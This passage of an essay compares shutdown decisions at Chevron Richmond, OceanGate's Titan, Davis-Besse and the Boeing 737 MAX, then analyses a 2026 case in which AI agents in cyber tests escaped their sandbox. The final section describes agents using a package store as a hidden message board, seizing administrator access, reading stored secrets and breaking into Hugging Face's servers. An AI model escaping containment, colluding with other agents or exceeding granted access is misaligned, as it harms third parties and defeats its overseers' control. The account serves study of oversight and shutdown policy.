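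The policy works for some hazards. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reports in *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) that Richmond staff had used it successfully when colleagues skipped a step in a procedure or wore the wrong protective equipment. Those mistakes are easy to see, and stopping to fix them causes little disruption. But someone who wants to shut down a whole processing unit because of a leak has to persuade people who may read the evidence differently.

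### Forty drips a minute

At about 3:50 pm an operator found an 18-inch puddle of oil under the crude unit, which separates crude oil by distillation. The oil was dripping from an insulated pipe 14 feet up, and the operator saw no way to isolate the pipe from the rest of the unit. Staff estimated the leak at 40 drips a minute. They judged it serious but too small to require a shutdown, and called the refinery's fire department.

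Inspectors told the group that corrosion was thinning the pipe, but measurements suggested it would last until 2016. The group therefore suspected a local cause, such as rubbing against a support, and called a contractor who might be able to clamp the hole. They decided to strip off the insulation while the unit was still running, so that they could look at the pipe and choose between a clamp and a shutdown.

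Firefighters first pulled at the insulation from the ground with a hooked pole, but gave up when the pipe moved. Contractors then built a scaffold, and two firefighters climbed it to cut away the metal covering. White vapour came out, and they carried on until oil-soaked insulation caught fire a few feet away. After their colleagues put the fire out, hose teams tried to knock off the remaining insulation with water. Oil was now spraying from the pipe, and managers decided to shut the unit down, which would take hours. The pipe ruptured about two hours and 40 minutes after the operator found the puddle.

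| Question | What people at the scene believed | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| How strong was the pipe? | Thick enough to last until 2016 | Too thin to contain the oil |
| How hot was the oil? | About 130°F, according to some firefighters | About 640°F, hot enough to ignite without a spark |
| Would a clamp work? | Possibly | No, because the pipe was probably too weak to support one |
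| Where was it safe to stand? | Outside a taped area 20 feet square | A fire engine 65 feet from the leak burned |

The vapour cloud engulfed 19 employees. Eighteen got out before it ignited about two minutes later. The nineteenth, a firefighter inside a fire engine, escaped through the flames in protective clothing. Six employees had minor injuries. In the following weeks, about 15,000 people from nearby communities sought medical treatment, and hospitals admitted around 20 of them.

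None of the 19 points where inspectors regularly measured the pipe was on the section that failed. That section contained very little silicon, and steel of that kind can corrode up to 16 times faster than steel with more. An extra inspection in 2002 had shown that the section had lost about a third of its wall thickness, but the only record was a note in a database, and nobody measured it again.

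Looking under the insulation may also have made the leak worse, since the tip of the firefighters' pole matches an apparent puncture in the failed section. The earlier calculation of how long a check may take assumed that the check does no damage, which was not a safe assumption here. A check is also worth making only if one of its possible results would justify continuing to operate, and here probably none would have. A clamp for this type of corrosion would have had to cover the whole affected length and could have taken days to build, so the Board thought that a proper analysis of every option would probably have led to a shutdown.

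### Why nobody stopped the unit

Some people at the scene were uneasy about removing the insulation, and some recommended a shutdown, but none formally used their stop-work authority. One told investigators about giving an opinion and then walking away, "because I let the head operator handle the decisions". Another suggested stopping to reconsider. When managers said the job was an emergency, that person dropped the argument for fear of being blamed for the delay.

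The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that programmes allowing workers to stop unsafe work can fail because people think someone more senior should decide, don't want to hold up the work, or fear reprisals. The Richmond refinery's own surveys had already shown signs of this. In 2008, 95 percent of operators and mechanics wanted to be able to stop anyone's unsafe work at any time, but only 68 percent said they would. The share who thought that stopping work could get them into trouble rose from 7 percent that year to 12 percent in 2010.

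Giving more of the 40 people at the leak the authority to stop would have added little protection, because they had heard the same misleading measurements and were deferring to the same managers. The Board cites a study of 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services, who stepped in for 39 percent of the unsafe acts they saw. At that rate, if ten people decided independently, the chance that none would step in is less than 1 percent. But the people at Richmond were not independent in this way, so they could all fail to step in together, like sensors that share a fault.

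They also had a precedent for keeping a leaking unit running. In April 2010 a pipe carrying hot jet fuel had leaked at the same refinery. Operators raised serious concerns, but the unit kept running for two days, until the leak became much worse.

### A rule for leaks

Chevron had written instructions for fires, oil spills and releases of hydrogen sulphide, but not for leaks like this one. Industry guidance warned that people investigating small leaks had wrongly assumed they knew the cause and had been caught unprepared when the leaks grew. But it suggested only that a refinery "may want to create" a procedure.

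The Board recommended that the American Petroleum Institute, which publishes the guidance, require every refinery to have a leak-response protocol. Under the suggested protocol, technical specialists meet the incident commander to establish the pressure, temperature, likely cause and worst case. The commander bases the danger zone on that worst case and keeps everyone but essential staff away. Staff then try to isolate the leaking pipe. If they can't, they shut the unit down when the fluid poses an immediate danger, for example because it is toxic or close to the temperature at which it ignites by itself.

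This shutdown rule would have worked at Richmond without anyone knowing how thick the pipe was. The operator who found the leak had already seen that the pipe could not be isolated, and the plant's instruments showed how hot the oil was. The Board thought there had been time for an emergency shutdown, or at least to empty the pipe of liquid. Chevron has since adopted its own protocol, which the Board says would require a shutdown for a similar leak.

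The recommendation has no time limit, though, so the specialists' meeting could itself cause a long delay. People could also disagree about what counts as "immediate danger" when the fluid is neither toxic nor very hot.

### The bang on dive 80

The company OceanGate used a submersible called the Titan to take paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, 3,840 metres down. Most of the Titan's hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder made of five layers glued together. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) describes a monitoring system that used acoustic sensors to pick up the sound of tiny cracks forming and strain gauges to measure how the hull deformed under pressure.

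The Titan did have a shutdown trigger. Thirty acoustic events above a set level during a dive produced a yellow warning, and 50 produced a red one, which meant the pilot was supposed to abort. But the count reset to zero on each dive and left out anything recorded at the surface, so the trigger couldn't keep a damaged hull from diving again. For that, OceanGate relied on people to examine the data afterwards. The company expected the hull to deteriorate gradually and start making sounds like those of its earlier hull and test models, which would show when to retire it.

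As the Titan came up from its 80th dive on 15 July 2022, people inside it and in a boat on the surface heard a loud bang. The sensors recorded a burst of acoustic activity and a sudden jump in some strain readings. The NTSB concluded that layers of the hull had probably separated after the Titan surfaced. If so, the warning system would not have counted the damage.

The BBC reports that OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, said the submersible had shifted in its frame. After looking at the strain and acoustic data, Rush told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." The Titan went back to the wreck twice that month and then made a third dive, to 2,954 metres.

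Those dives did provide an answer, but OceanGate missed it. The company plotted strain and depth side by side against time. NTSB investigators plotted strain against depth, which is the standard way to study how a material responds to load. Up to dive 80, the strain rose in a straight line as the Titan descended. On the next three dives, the plots from some gauges curved near the surface but were still straight at depth, which showed that the hull had changed and not the gauges. OceanGate could have drawn the same graph after dive 81.

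The safe return from dives 81 and 82 was only weak evidence that the hull was sound. Suppose there was an even chance that the bang had left the hull damaged, and that a damaged hull had a 10 percent chance of failing on each deep dive. Two safe dives would then reduce the probability of damage only from 50 to about 45 percent.

On 18 June 2023, on its first deep dive of the new season, the Titan imploded at about 3,360 metres, killing Rush and the four others on board. The NTSB found that the hull must have suffered further damage after dive 82, possibly while it stood outdoors in the Canadian winter or when a ship towed it across the open ocean. The US Coast Guard, which investigated separately, thought the failure had probably started in a glued joint at the front or in the carbon fibre nearby, according to gCaptain. Despite this uncertainty, the NTSB concluded that OceanGate should have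 taken the Titan out of service immediately after dive 80.

### When discretion helps

At both Richmond and OceanGate, staff had evidence of a breach but didn't know its extent, and they had no rule for what to do next. The drips at Richmond proved that the pipe was leaking, while the bang on the Titan had more than one possible explanation. Both systems stayed in use, and people tried to find out more by continuing to operate them. OceanGate did have a clear rule for lost communications, which required the Titan to start ascending 60 minutes after losing contact with the surface.

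A good argument for discretion is that nobody can write rules for situations they haven't foreseen. This partly applies to the Titan, because there were no recognised standards for carbon-fibre submersible hulls. OceanGate had to choose its own warning levels, and a materials specialist's reading of the right graph would have been a better guide than the count of acoustic events. But because the hull was of a new kind, there was also little experience to support a harmless explanation, which was a reason to require more evidence before diving again. The situation at Richmond was familiar. The refining industry had known about the corrosion problem with low-silicon steel since at least 1974, and Chevron's own manual warned that this corrosion tends to cause ruptures or large leaks instead of pinholes.

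Fixed rules can also cause needless stops. On a dive in July 2021, Rush heard a noise like "a slap of the ruler on the table", but the NTSB dates the first detectable sign of damage to a year later. A rule that grounded the Titan after any loud noise might have cancelled the rest of the 2021 season unnecessarily. A rule that required both a loud noise and a jump in the strain readings would have been more selective, and dive 80 would still have triggered it.

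Such a rule could have been worth its cost even if the hull usually turned out to be sound. Suppose keeping the Titan ashore for a pressure test cost $2 million, and five deaths count as a loss of $50 million. A 4 percent chance of failure on the next dive would then have been enough to justify the test. OceanGate had no good basis for a lower estimate, because it had not done enough testing to know how strong the hull was.

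Richmond is evidence against the argument that experts on the spot know more than the people who write rules. Inspectors and engineers were there, but they had data on the wrong parts of the pipe. Chevron's metals specialists had recommended in 2009 that refineries inspect every section of pipes like this one, but nobody effectively consulted such specialists during the leak. A written rule could have given the people at the scene the specialists' knowledge.

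Expert judgement did work once at OceanGate. In 2019 an employee found a crack in the Titan's first hull, and the director of engineering told Rush that the hull was finished and refused to approve that summer's expedition. OceanGate cancelled it and later scrapped the hull after further tests. But the company also dismissed the director soon after his refusal, so anyone who later considered objecting had reason to expect to be dismissed too.

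Discretion therefore seems safest when people can use it to stop early but not to continue after a fixed signal has appeared. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board wanted to keep stop-work authority and add a leak rule. It recommended that California give refinery workers a legal right to stop work they think is unsafe until the employer resolves the problem or the regulator steps in.

But a better rule might not have saved the Titan. BBC's *Titan implosion that killed all five on board was 'preventable', says report* quotes the Coast Guard's finding of "glaring disparities" between OceanGate's written safety protocols and its actual practices. According to The Jerusalem Post, the company never aborted a dive because of a monitoring alert, though this alone doesn't show that it ignored a red warning. Rush ran the company, piloted the submersible and decided whether the data justified another dive.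 No country had registered or inspected the Titan, and OceanGate had abandoned plans for independent certification, so no outside inspector had to approve the hull before it dived again.

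## When a regulator must order the shutdown: Davis-Besse and the Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the Titan, nuclear reactors and airliners have regulators with the power to stop them, but a regulator who suspects a breach usually knows less about the system than the company that runs it. Incomplete evidence then leads to a shutdown if the operator has the burden of showing that the system is safe, as under the "ruled out" wording, but not if the regulator must show that it is dangerous, as under "confirmed".

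### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof is separate from the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be. A regulator that has the burden can still act quickly if the standard is low. When the NRC orders a reactor to shut down immediately, the company can ask a hearing officer to suspend the order by arguing that it rests on "mere suspicion" instead of adequate evidence, but it must obey the order in the meantime. The NRC therefore needs some evidence to order a shutdown, but much less than proof.

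As with those two wordings, the burden of proof affects how much evidence there is, because a company that may keep running its system until somebody proves a breach has little reason to look for one.

A good objection to putting the whole burden of proof on the operator is that nobody can prove the absence of every possible defect, and a regulator could always ask for one more test. The usual compromise is to ask the operator for "reasonable assurance" of safety. In 2001 the NRC had to decide whether the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had provided it.

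### Cracks at similar reactors

In February 2001, staff at the Oconee nuclear station in South Carolina found small deposits of boric acid on a reactor vessel's head, the heavy steel lid bolted on top of the vessel. Reactor coolant contains boric acid, so the deposits indicated a leak. Staff traced it to the nozzles, metal tubes that pass through the head and hold the control rod drives. Nine of the 69 nozzles had cracks.

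US plants had been finding cracks along the length of such nozzles since 1993. But two of the Oconee nozzles had cracks running almost halfway round. This was new, and more dangerous because if a crack went far enough round, the pressure inside the vessel could eject the nozzle and leave a hole for the coolant to escape through. Travers (2001), in *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*, put the leakage from the Oconee nozzles at less than a gallon a year, far too little for ordinary leak monitors to detect.

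In August 2001 the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect all their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when the plant would be shut for refuelling anyway.

By November the evidence from other plants was strong. Ten high-risk plants had recently carried out inspections, and nine had found cracks. Davis-Besse was one of seven plants designed by Babcock & Wilcox. The other six all had leaking nozzles, and three had cracks running round a nozzle, the more dangerous kind. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of something occurring in the next case from how often it occurred in earlier cases, when nothing else is known. It gives an 88 percent chance that Davis-Besse was leaking too, and a 50 percent chance that it had the more dangerous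 kind of crack.

The evidence from Davis-Besse itself was weak. Its staff had viewed 65 of its 69 nozzles by remote camera in 1996, 50 in 1998 and 45 in 2000. Boric acid deposits hid the rest, and FirstEnergy attributed the deposits to leaks from other parts. The hidden nozzles weakened FirstEnergy's case if it had to prove the nozzles were sound, but helped it if the NRC had to prove there was a leak.

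### Eight days in November

On 21 November William Travers, the NRC's executive director for operations, sent the agency's commissioners a draft order that would require FirstEnergy to shut down the plant by 31 December. The company could not restart it until it had inspected every nozzle and the NRC's staff had accepted the results.

The draft order called it "highly probable" that Davis-Besse was already leaking through its pressure boundary, which its licence prohibited. The order's legal basis was that the NRC lacked reasonable assurance of safety, so the NRC did not have to prove there was a leak. It lacked that assurance partly because FirstEnergy's analysis relied on assumptions that nobody could check without the inspection.

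According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the US Congress's auditors, the NRC told FirstEnergy at the end of November that the order was with the commissioners. It asked what the company could do to make the order unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February 2002. Until then it would run the reactor 7°F cooler, to slow the cracking, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke. The NRC accepted and dropped the order.

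One NRC official called the measures "window dressing", because such a small drop in temperature would barely slow a crack over seven weeks. NRC staff did think a dedicated operator would reduce the risk significantly. After approving the plan, they learned that FirstEnergy meant to give the job to someone who already had other duties.

Before accepting the offer, NRC managers asked the staff whether they were concerned about running until February. Some were, but none said that the cracks were probably bad enough to eject a nozzle. The draft order had required FirstEnergy to show that the plant was safe, but the managers were now asking whether anyone thought it was dangerous. So little was known about the nozzles that there could easily be too little evidence to show either. GAO found no record of how FirstEnergy's offer met the safety principles that the staff had said the plant failed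 to meet.

### What the inspection found

Davis-Besse shut down in February as agreed. On 7 March 2002 workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the vessel head. Coolant leaking from a cracked nozzle had left boric acid on the head, and the acid had eaten through the six-inch-thick steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the coolant. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. FirstEnergy later estimated the leak at 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit for unidentified leaks. The plant stayed shut for two years.

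An NRC spokesman told Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) that the agency would have shut down the plant immediately if it had known about the hole. But it could have learned about the hole only from the inspection it had agreed to postpone. GAO called this a "Catch-22" because the NRC wanted proof before ordering a shutdown but couldn't get it while the plant was running.

Investigators disagree about how quickly the hole formed. GAO thought it had probably taken several years and, according to CBS News, concluded that an earlier shutdown would have revealed the hole. In 2007, the NRC learned of an analysis FirstEnergy had commissioned for an insurance dispute, which found that the hole could have formed in as little as a few weeks. The company had a financial interest in that finding. If the analysis is right, much of the damage may have happened during the extra weeks of operation,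 and a December inspection could have caught the cracked nozzle before then. The case for inspecting in December is strong whether the hole took weeks or years to form.

Other countries had acted on less evidence. France required plants to remove the insulation and inspect the nozzles at every refuelling, and to inspect more often once they found a crack. Japan replaced the vessel heads it considered most vulnerable before anyone had found cracks in them.

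### Did the NRC demand absolute proof?

In a December 2002 report on the decision, the NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, found that the agency appeared to have informally set an "unreasonably high burden of requiring absolute proof of a safety problem" before it would shut down a plant. The Inspector General also concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely because it wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of shutting down early.

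NRC chairman Richard Meserve rejected both findings in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003). He wrote that the draft order would not have required absolute proof, and that the agency would certainly have issued it if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date. The original request had allowed plants to argue for a later date. He added that the inspection had vindicated the staff, because the cracks were of the size and type they had predicted. The corrosion was a different problem that nobody had known about, and he called judging the decision by it "Monday-morning quarterbacking."

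Meserve has a point about hindsight, since the staff had assessed the risk of a nozzle breaking off and their assessment of the cracks held up. But when a regulator asks an operator to demonstrate safety, an inspection may also find dangers the regulator hasn't thought of. If the regulator has to prove danger, it can act only on dangers it already suspects.

Meserve's reply also conceded part of the Inspector General's finding. He wrote that the staff could not have based an order on a breach of the plant's licence without an established leak. A very high probability of a violation was therefore not enough to enforce the NRC's clearest rule, which allowed no leakage. The broader standard of reasonable assurance did not require an established leak, but it left far more room for negotiation. The official responsible for issuing the order told the Inspector General that there had been no regulatory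 basis for it and no intention of issuing it. According to Meserve, no senior colleague remembered hearing those doubts.

The deadline was also weak because it had no scientific basis. The NRC had chosen 31 December to give plants five months to prepare, and the Inspector General found that staff could not explain why that date was any safer than 1 January. Almost any deadline fails that test, since one more day rarely adds much risk. A regulator can defend a date more easily if it specifies in advance what an operator must show to get an extension. GAO found that the NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant, so staff had borrowed the guidance for licence amendments. GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance for shutdown decisions, but the NRC disagreed.

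### A risk estimate that left out the corrosion

Some NRC officials said they had relied on a calculation of the risk. The staff estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious loss of coolant. They then used FirstEnergy's estimate that such an accident would damage the reactor core about once in 370 times. Multiplying the two gives about 1 in 18,500 per year, which roughly doubled the plant's existing risk of core damage. For the seven extra weeks, the NRC put the added risk at about 1 in 200,000. (Taking seven fifty-seconds of the annual figure gives about 1 in 140,000.)

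Even these figures exceeded the NRC's own guidelines. The agency would not normally approve a licence change that added a risk of more than 1 in 100,000 per year, and the estimate was more than five times that. For temporary changes the guideline was 1 in 2 million, and the estimate was 1 in 200,000, ten times higher. NRC officials replied that the risk would last only seven weeks and that the agency had accepted much higher risks at other plants. They also disputed using the 1 in 200,000 figure, although it appears in the agency's written assessment.

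The break-even formula is more favorable to the NRC. If an early shutdown would have cost $20 million and the chance of core damage was 1 in 200,000, the accident would have had to cause $4 trillion of harm to justify the shutdown. So if the estimate was sound, the delay was reasonable.

But GAO's consultants found that the estimate was too low, mainly because it left out corrosion of the vessel head. The NRC had known such corrosion was possible since at least 1994, when an internal memo concluded that a leaking nozzle could corrode the head but would take six to nine years to threaten its strength. The staff also hadn't calculated a margin of error, and the consultants thought it would have been large enough to make the estimate's value questionable. If the true risk was 100 times higher than estimated, $40 billion of harm would have been enough to justify the shutdown, and a nuclear accident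 could plausibly cause that much.

### The 737 MAX after the first crash

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia. The plane had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. The sensor was faulty, so the software repeatedly forced the nose down. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane. The agency issued an emergency directive on 7 November and completed a risk analysis on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal. The directive reminded pilots how to respond if the plane pushed its own nose down. It did not mention MCAS, as Aerospace America (2019) notes.

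According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on its MAX investigation, the FAA predicted in a risk analysis that, even with the directive in force, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during its 30-year life if Boeing didn't fix MCAS. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the planes keep flying.

The Committee describes the prediction as one crash every two years, but that rate is for a fleet of 4,800 planes, most of which did not exist yet. If each plane flew for 30 years, the prediction works out to about one crash per 9,600 plane-years of service. With some 400 planes in service until July, the chance of another crash before the fix would have been between 2 and 3 percent. This rough figure explains how officials could have thought the wait acceptable, though it is still a high chance of losing an airliner and everyone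 on board.

The prediction also depended on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If one in ten failed, the chance of a crash before July would have been above 20 percent. Evidence from 2012 suggested that the assumption was too optimistic. One of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond to this kind of fault within four seconds. The Committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

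This problem is common when the regulator has the burden of proof, because the company may hold the evidence the regulator needs. If Boeing had needed to show that pilots could cope before the planes flew again, it would have had to produce test results, and the FAA could have asked about failures. According to AVweb, a later review by the US Department of Transportation found that the FAA lacked measured data on how pilots react to abnormal situations.

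Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after both crashes, told Congress in December 2019 that the agency had not known the root cause of the first crash when it did the analysis. In later written answers, he said the FAA had known that a faulty sensor had set off MCAS, and had decided by the time of the directive that Boeing must change the design. The FAA did not need the results of the full investigation, which took a year, to know that the software was dangerous. Yet in February 2019 its head of aviation safety was still describing the crash to members of Congress as a "one-off".

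### Three days in March

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff. It was the model's second fatal crash, and the two killed 346 people. Over the next three days, regulators around the world had much the same public information but drew different conclusions from it.

| Date | Regulator | Decision | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China | Grounded | Two new planes of the same model had crashed soon after takeoff |
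| 12 March | European Union | Grounded | It could not exclude similar causes |
| 12 March | United States | Kept flying | Its review had found no basis for grounding |
| 13 March | Canada | Grounded | Satellite tracking suggested similar flight paths, though not conclusively |
| 13 March | United States | Grounded | Better satellite data and evidence from the crash site linked the two crashes |

The European regulator in effect applied the "ruled out" wording, while the FAA wanted positive evidence of a link. Flying's *FAA Overruled Engineers on Boeing 737 Max Grounding, DOT Watchdog Says* reports that the FAA was the last aviation authority in the world to ground the plane.

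The FAA also knew more than the others. It had its own risk analysis from December, and engineers in its Seattle office recommended grounding the plane because the crashes looked similar. The Independent reports that one engineer's preliminary estimate put the risk of another crash at more than 13 times the level in FAA guidelines. An FAA official said the analysis suggested a 25 percent chance of an accident within 60 days. The engineer lacked detailed flight data and never completed the analysis, and managers never reviewed it.

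The FAA's defence is that it wanted better data before making such a costly decision. Wallace, reporting for CNN, notes that some data suggested the crashes did not involve the same system. Regulators can't ground a model after every accident, and most accidents have causes that affect only one flight. But this was the second crash of a new model in less than five months, and the FAA already knew of a design fault that could cause a crash. It could have grounded the planes while it waited for the data, as European regulators did.

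If the engineer's figure was right and the whole fleet had kept flying, the chance of a third crash during the three-day wait would have been about 1 in 70. No plane crashed in that time, and other regulators had reduced the risk by grounding their planes. The earlier wait, from December to March, allowed the second crash, which killed 157 people.

The FAA may also have had more to lose from a needless grounding than the other regulators did. It had certified the MAX, so grounding it cast doubt on the agency's own work, and Boeing was an American company. China had neither reason to wait. The plane stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months, which cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*. Much of that cost would have been hard to avoid whenever the grounding began, because Boeing had to fix the design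 anyway.

The FAA has since had another internal dispute about the 737 MAX. In 2023 a device meant to protect the engine filled the cabin of one MAX and the cockpit of another with smoke. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that one FAA team recommended changing takeoff procedures for every operator as a temporary fix. The resulting disagreement led the Department of Transportation's inspector general to investigate how the agency handled the problem.

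### Temporary risks and fixed dates

The NRC and the FAA both accepted a risk because it was supposed to be temporary. The NRC had a firm shutdown date, which Davis-Besse met, while the FAA had only a forecast of when the changes to MCAS would be ready. On 27 November 2018, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that they would be ready in "maybe six weeks-ish". A few days later, the FAA was expecting them by July 2019. The FAA did not let the 737 MAX fly again until November 2020.

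Suppose the FAA had held Boeing to its own estimate and ordered the planes grounded if the fix wasn't ready by mid-January. Boeing would have missed the deadline, and the Ethiopian plane would have been on the ground on 10 March. The order would have made Boeing responsible for delivering the fix or justifying more time, without requiring the FAA to prove in November that the MAX was too dangerous to fly. Instead, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more planes between the two crashes.

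A ready remedy makes it easier to ground a fleet on weak evidence. In November 2025 regulators quickly grounded the MD-11 cargo jet after a UPS plane crashed and ordered a software change on the Airbus A320. When an order requires a software change that already exists, a false alarm keeps each plane out of service only until the change is installed. A grounding without a known remedy has no clear end, so a regulator is more reluctant to order one and the manufacturer has a stronger reason to find the fault.

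## What AI companies did on partial evidence of a breach in 2026

FirstEnergy and Boeing each had a regulator that could order a shutdown. When AI agents went beyond the limits of their tests in 2026, the organisations responsible for the tests had to decide for themselves whether to stop. OpenAI staff saw agents crossing a boundary in late May, but the company did not end the tests until 19 July. By then the agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

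### The sandbox as a safety boundary

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as running commands on a computer. During training and tests, a sandbox keeps those commands from affecting other systems, using operating limits and software that separates it from other machines. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company intended agents in many of its training environments to have no internet access, and most agents to work in isolation from one another.

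The tests that led to the break-in measured how well models could attack computer systems. In one, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it ran the test without the filters that stop its public products from helping with attacks. The sandbox therefore had to contain agents whose task was to exploit software, with fewer other safeguards in place than usual.

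The sandbox was also not fully isolated, because OpenAI let agents install software from an internal package store that could fetch files from the internet. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, agents misused the store to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

The agents did this mostly when they were stuck. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the tests, 93 percent came from those 198.

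### What staff saw in May and June

On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in the package store asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found these notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet through the store. At about that time a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and instances of internet access that the company had not allowed.

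This was a breach, though it had done no known harm. It was easy to underrate because the agents had written their notes with access that OpenAI had given them. OpenAI's report doesn't explain what the team did about it. Agents kept using the board and the internet route in June.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package store to exchange messages and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. They seem to have missed a more serious event the day before, when agents obtained administrator access to the store. Responders found evidence of this only on 5 July.

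| Signal | What staff knew | What they apparently didn't know | Who lacked the information | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board, and agents had reached the internet | How far either had spread | Leaders who handled the July incident | No stop |
| 27 June | Agents in a test were using the board and the network in ways nobody intended | Agents had administrator access to the package store | The same leaders | The run continued |
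| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the package store | Why the message board mattered | The same leaders | Repair, then restart on 7 July |
| 19 July | Someone or something was misusing the store's accounts | Agents had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, until 20 July | Tests stopped the same day |

OpenAI said that the board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response in July. That wording leaves open whether anyone had tried to tell them.

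### Finding the source of an alert

OpenAI doesn't give the on-call staff's reasons, but their advice is defensible. ExploitGym instructs agents to attack software, so a security tool is bound to raise alerts during a run. If staff stopped the test at every alert, they would finish very few tests. The scanning was also inside OpenAI's own research network, and no outsider had reported a problem.

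The responders had found the source of the alert but had not shown that it was harmless. Each agent in ExploitGym was given a target to attack, but exchanging messages with agents on other tasks and exploring the company's network were not part of the assignment. Reactor operators who trace a leak to a cracked pipe also know its source, but they are not allowed any leakage of that kind.

Either wording of a shutdown rule would have required a stop on 27 June, because nobody had ruled out a breach and the responders had confirmed one, though they didn't know its extent. OpenAI needed a rule that counted messages between isolated agents as a breach more than it needed a more cautious standard of evidence.

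Suppose pausing the run for three days would have cost $200,000 in delayed research, and a break-in at another company would have caused $10 million in harm. A 2 percent chance of a break-in would have justified the pause. Staff who believed the agents could not reach the internet might have put the chance lower. The team that had seen internet access in May had reason to put it higher, but OpenAI's report gives no sign that the responders knew about it. A running score can combine weak signals only if the people who see them report to the same place.

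### The restart on 7 July

The agents used the package store so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day responders opened a security incident and found an unauthorised account and other changes, which showed that agents had administrator control. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness the agents had used. A rebuilt store was running early on 6 July, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

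The repair seemed to work at first, because three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new store failed. But shortly after midnight Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on 8 July, when the rebuilt store had been online for less than 47 hours, agents reached the internet through it again. By that afternoon they also had a new message board.

The leaders repaired the compromised server, and the rebuild wiped the old board as a side effect. If they had understood the board, they might have asked how so many separate agents had learned of the same weakness and whether the agents would look for another.

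There was good reason to expect that they would. The model that later drove the break-in was being trained while the board and the internet route were open. OpenAI afterwards studied one of the training runs that produced it and found that agents probed their surroundings for unintended routes more often as the run went on. Some had earned rewards for doing so, and rebuilding the server did not change what the model had learned.

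The condition for restarting mattered at least as much as the decision to stop. As far as its report shows, OpenAI restarted its tests without examining the agents, much as Enbridge restarted its pumps at Marshall without inspecting the pipe. A stop on 27 June might not have protected Hugging Face either. If staff had made a similar repair and resumed two days later, agents could have found another way out, as they did in July.

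### Eleven days without an alert

Between 11 and 13 July, agents trying to cheat on the test ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. METR, which evaluates AI models, and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the new message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

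In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face server to having high-level control of several groups of machines. A manager who heard of the first intrusion in the evening and called a meeting for the next morning would have been too late to prevent this.

OpenAI's report records no alert between the restart and 19 July. The company had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, when it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and staff had received one on 27 June and let the run continue.

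The attack died down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data.

### Stopping the tests, and then the model

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity involving the package store's accounts. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents were moving through OpenAI's own systems. At about 14:43 they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Just before 16:00 they took control of a machine underneath their sandbox. Under the 30-minute limit that OpenAI later adopted, the runs would have been due to stop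 at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

The responders stopped before they knew the full extent of the breach. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of its own incident, which was strong evidence that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

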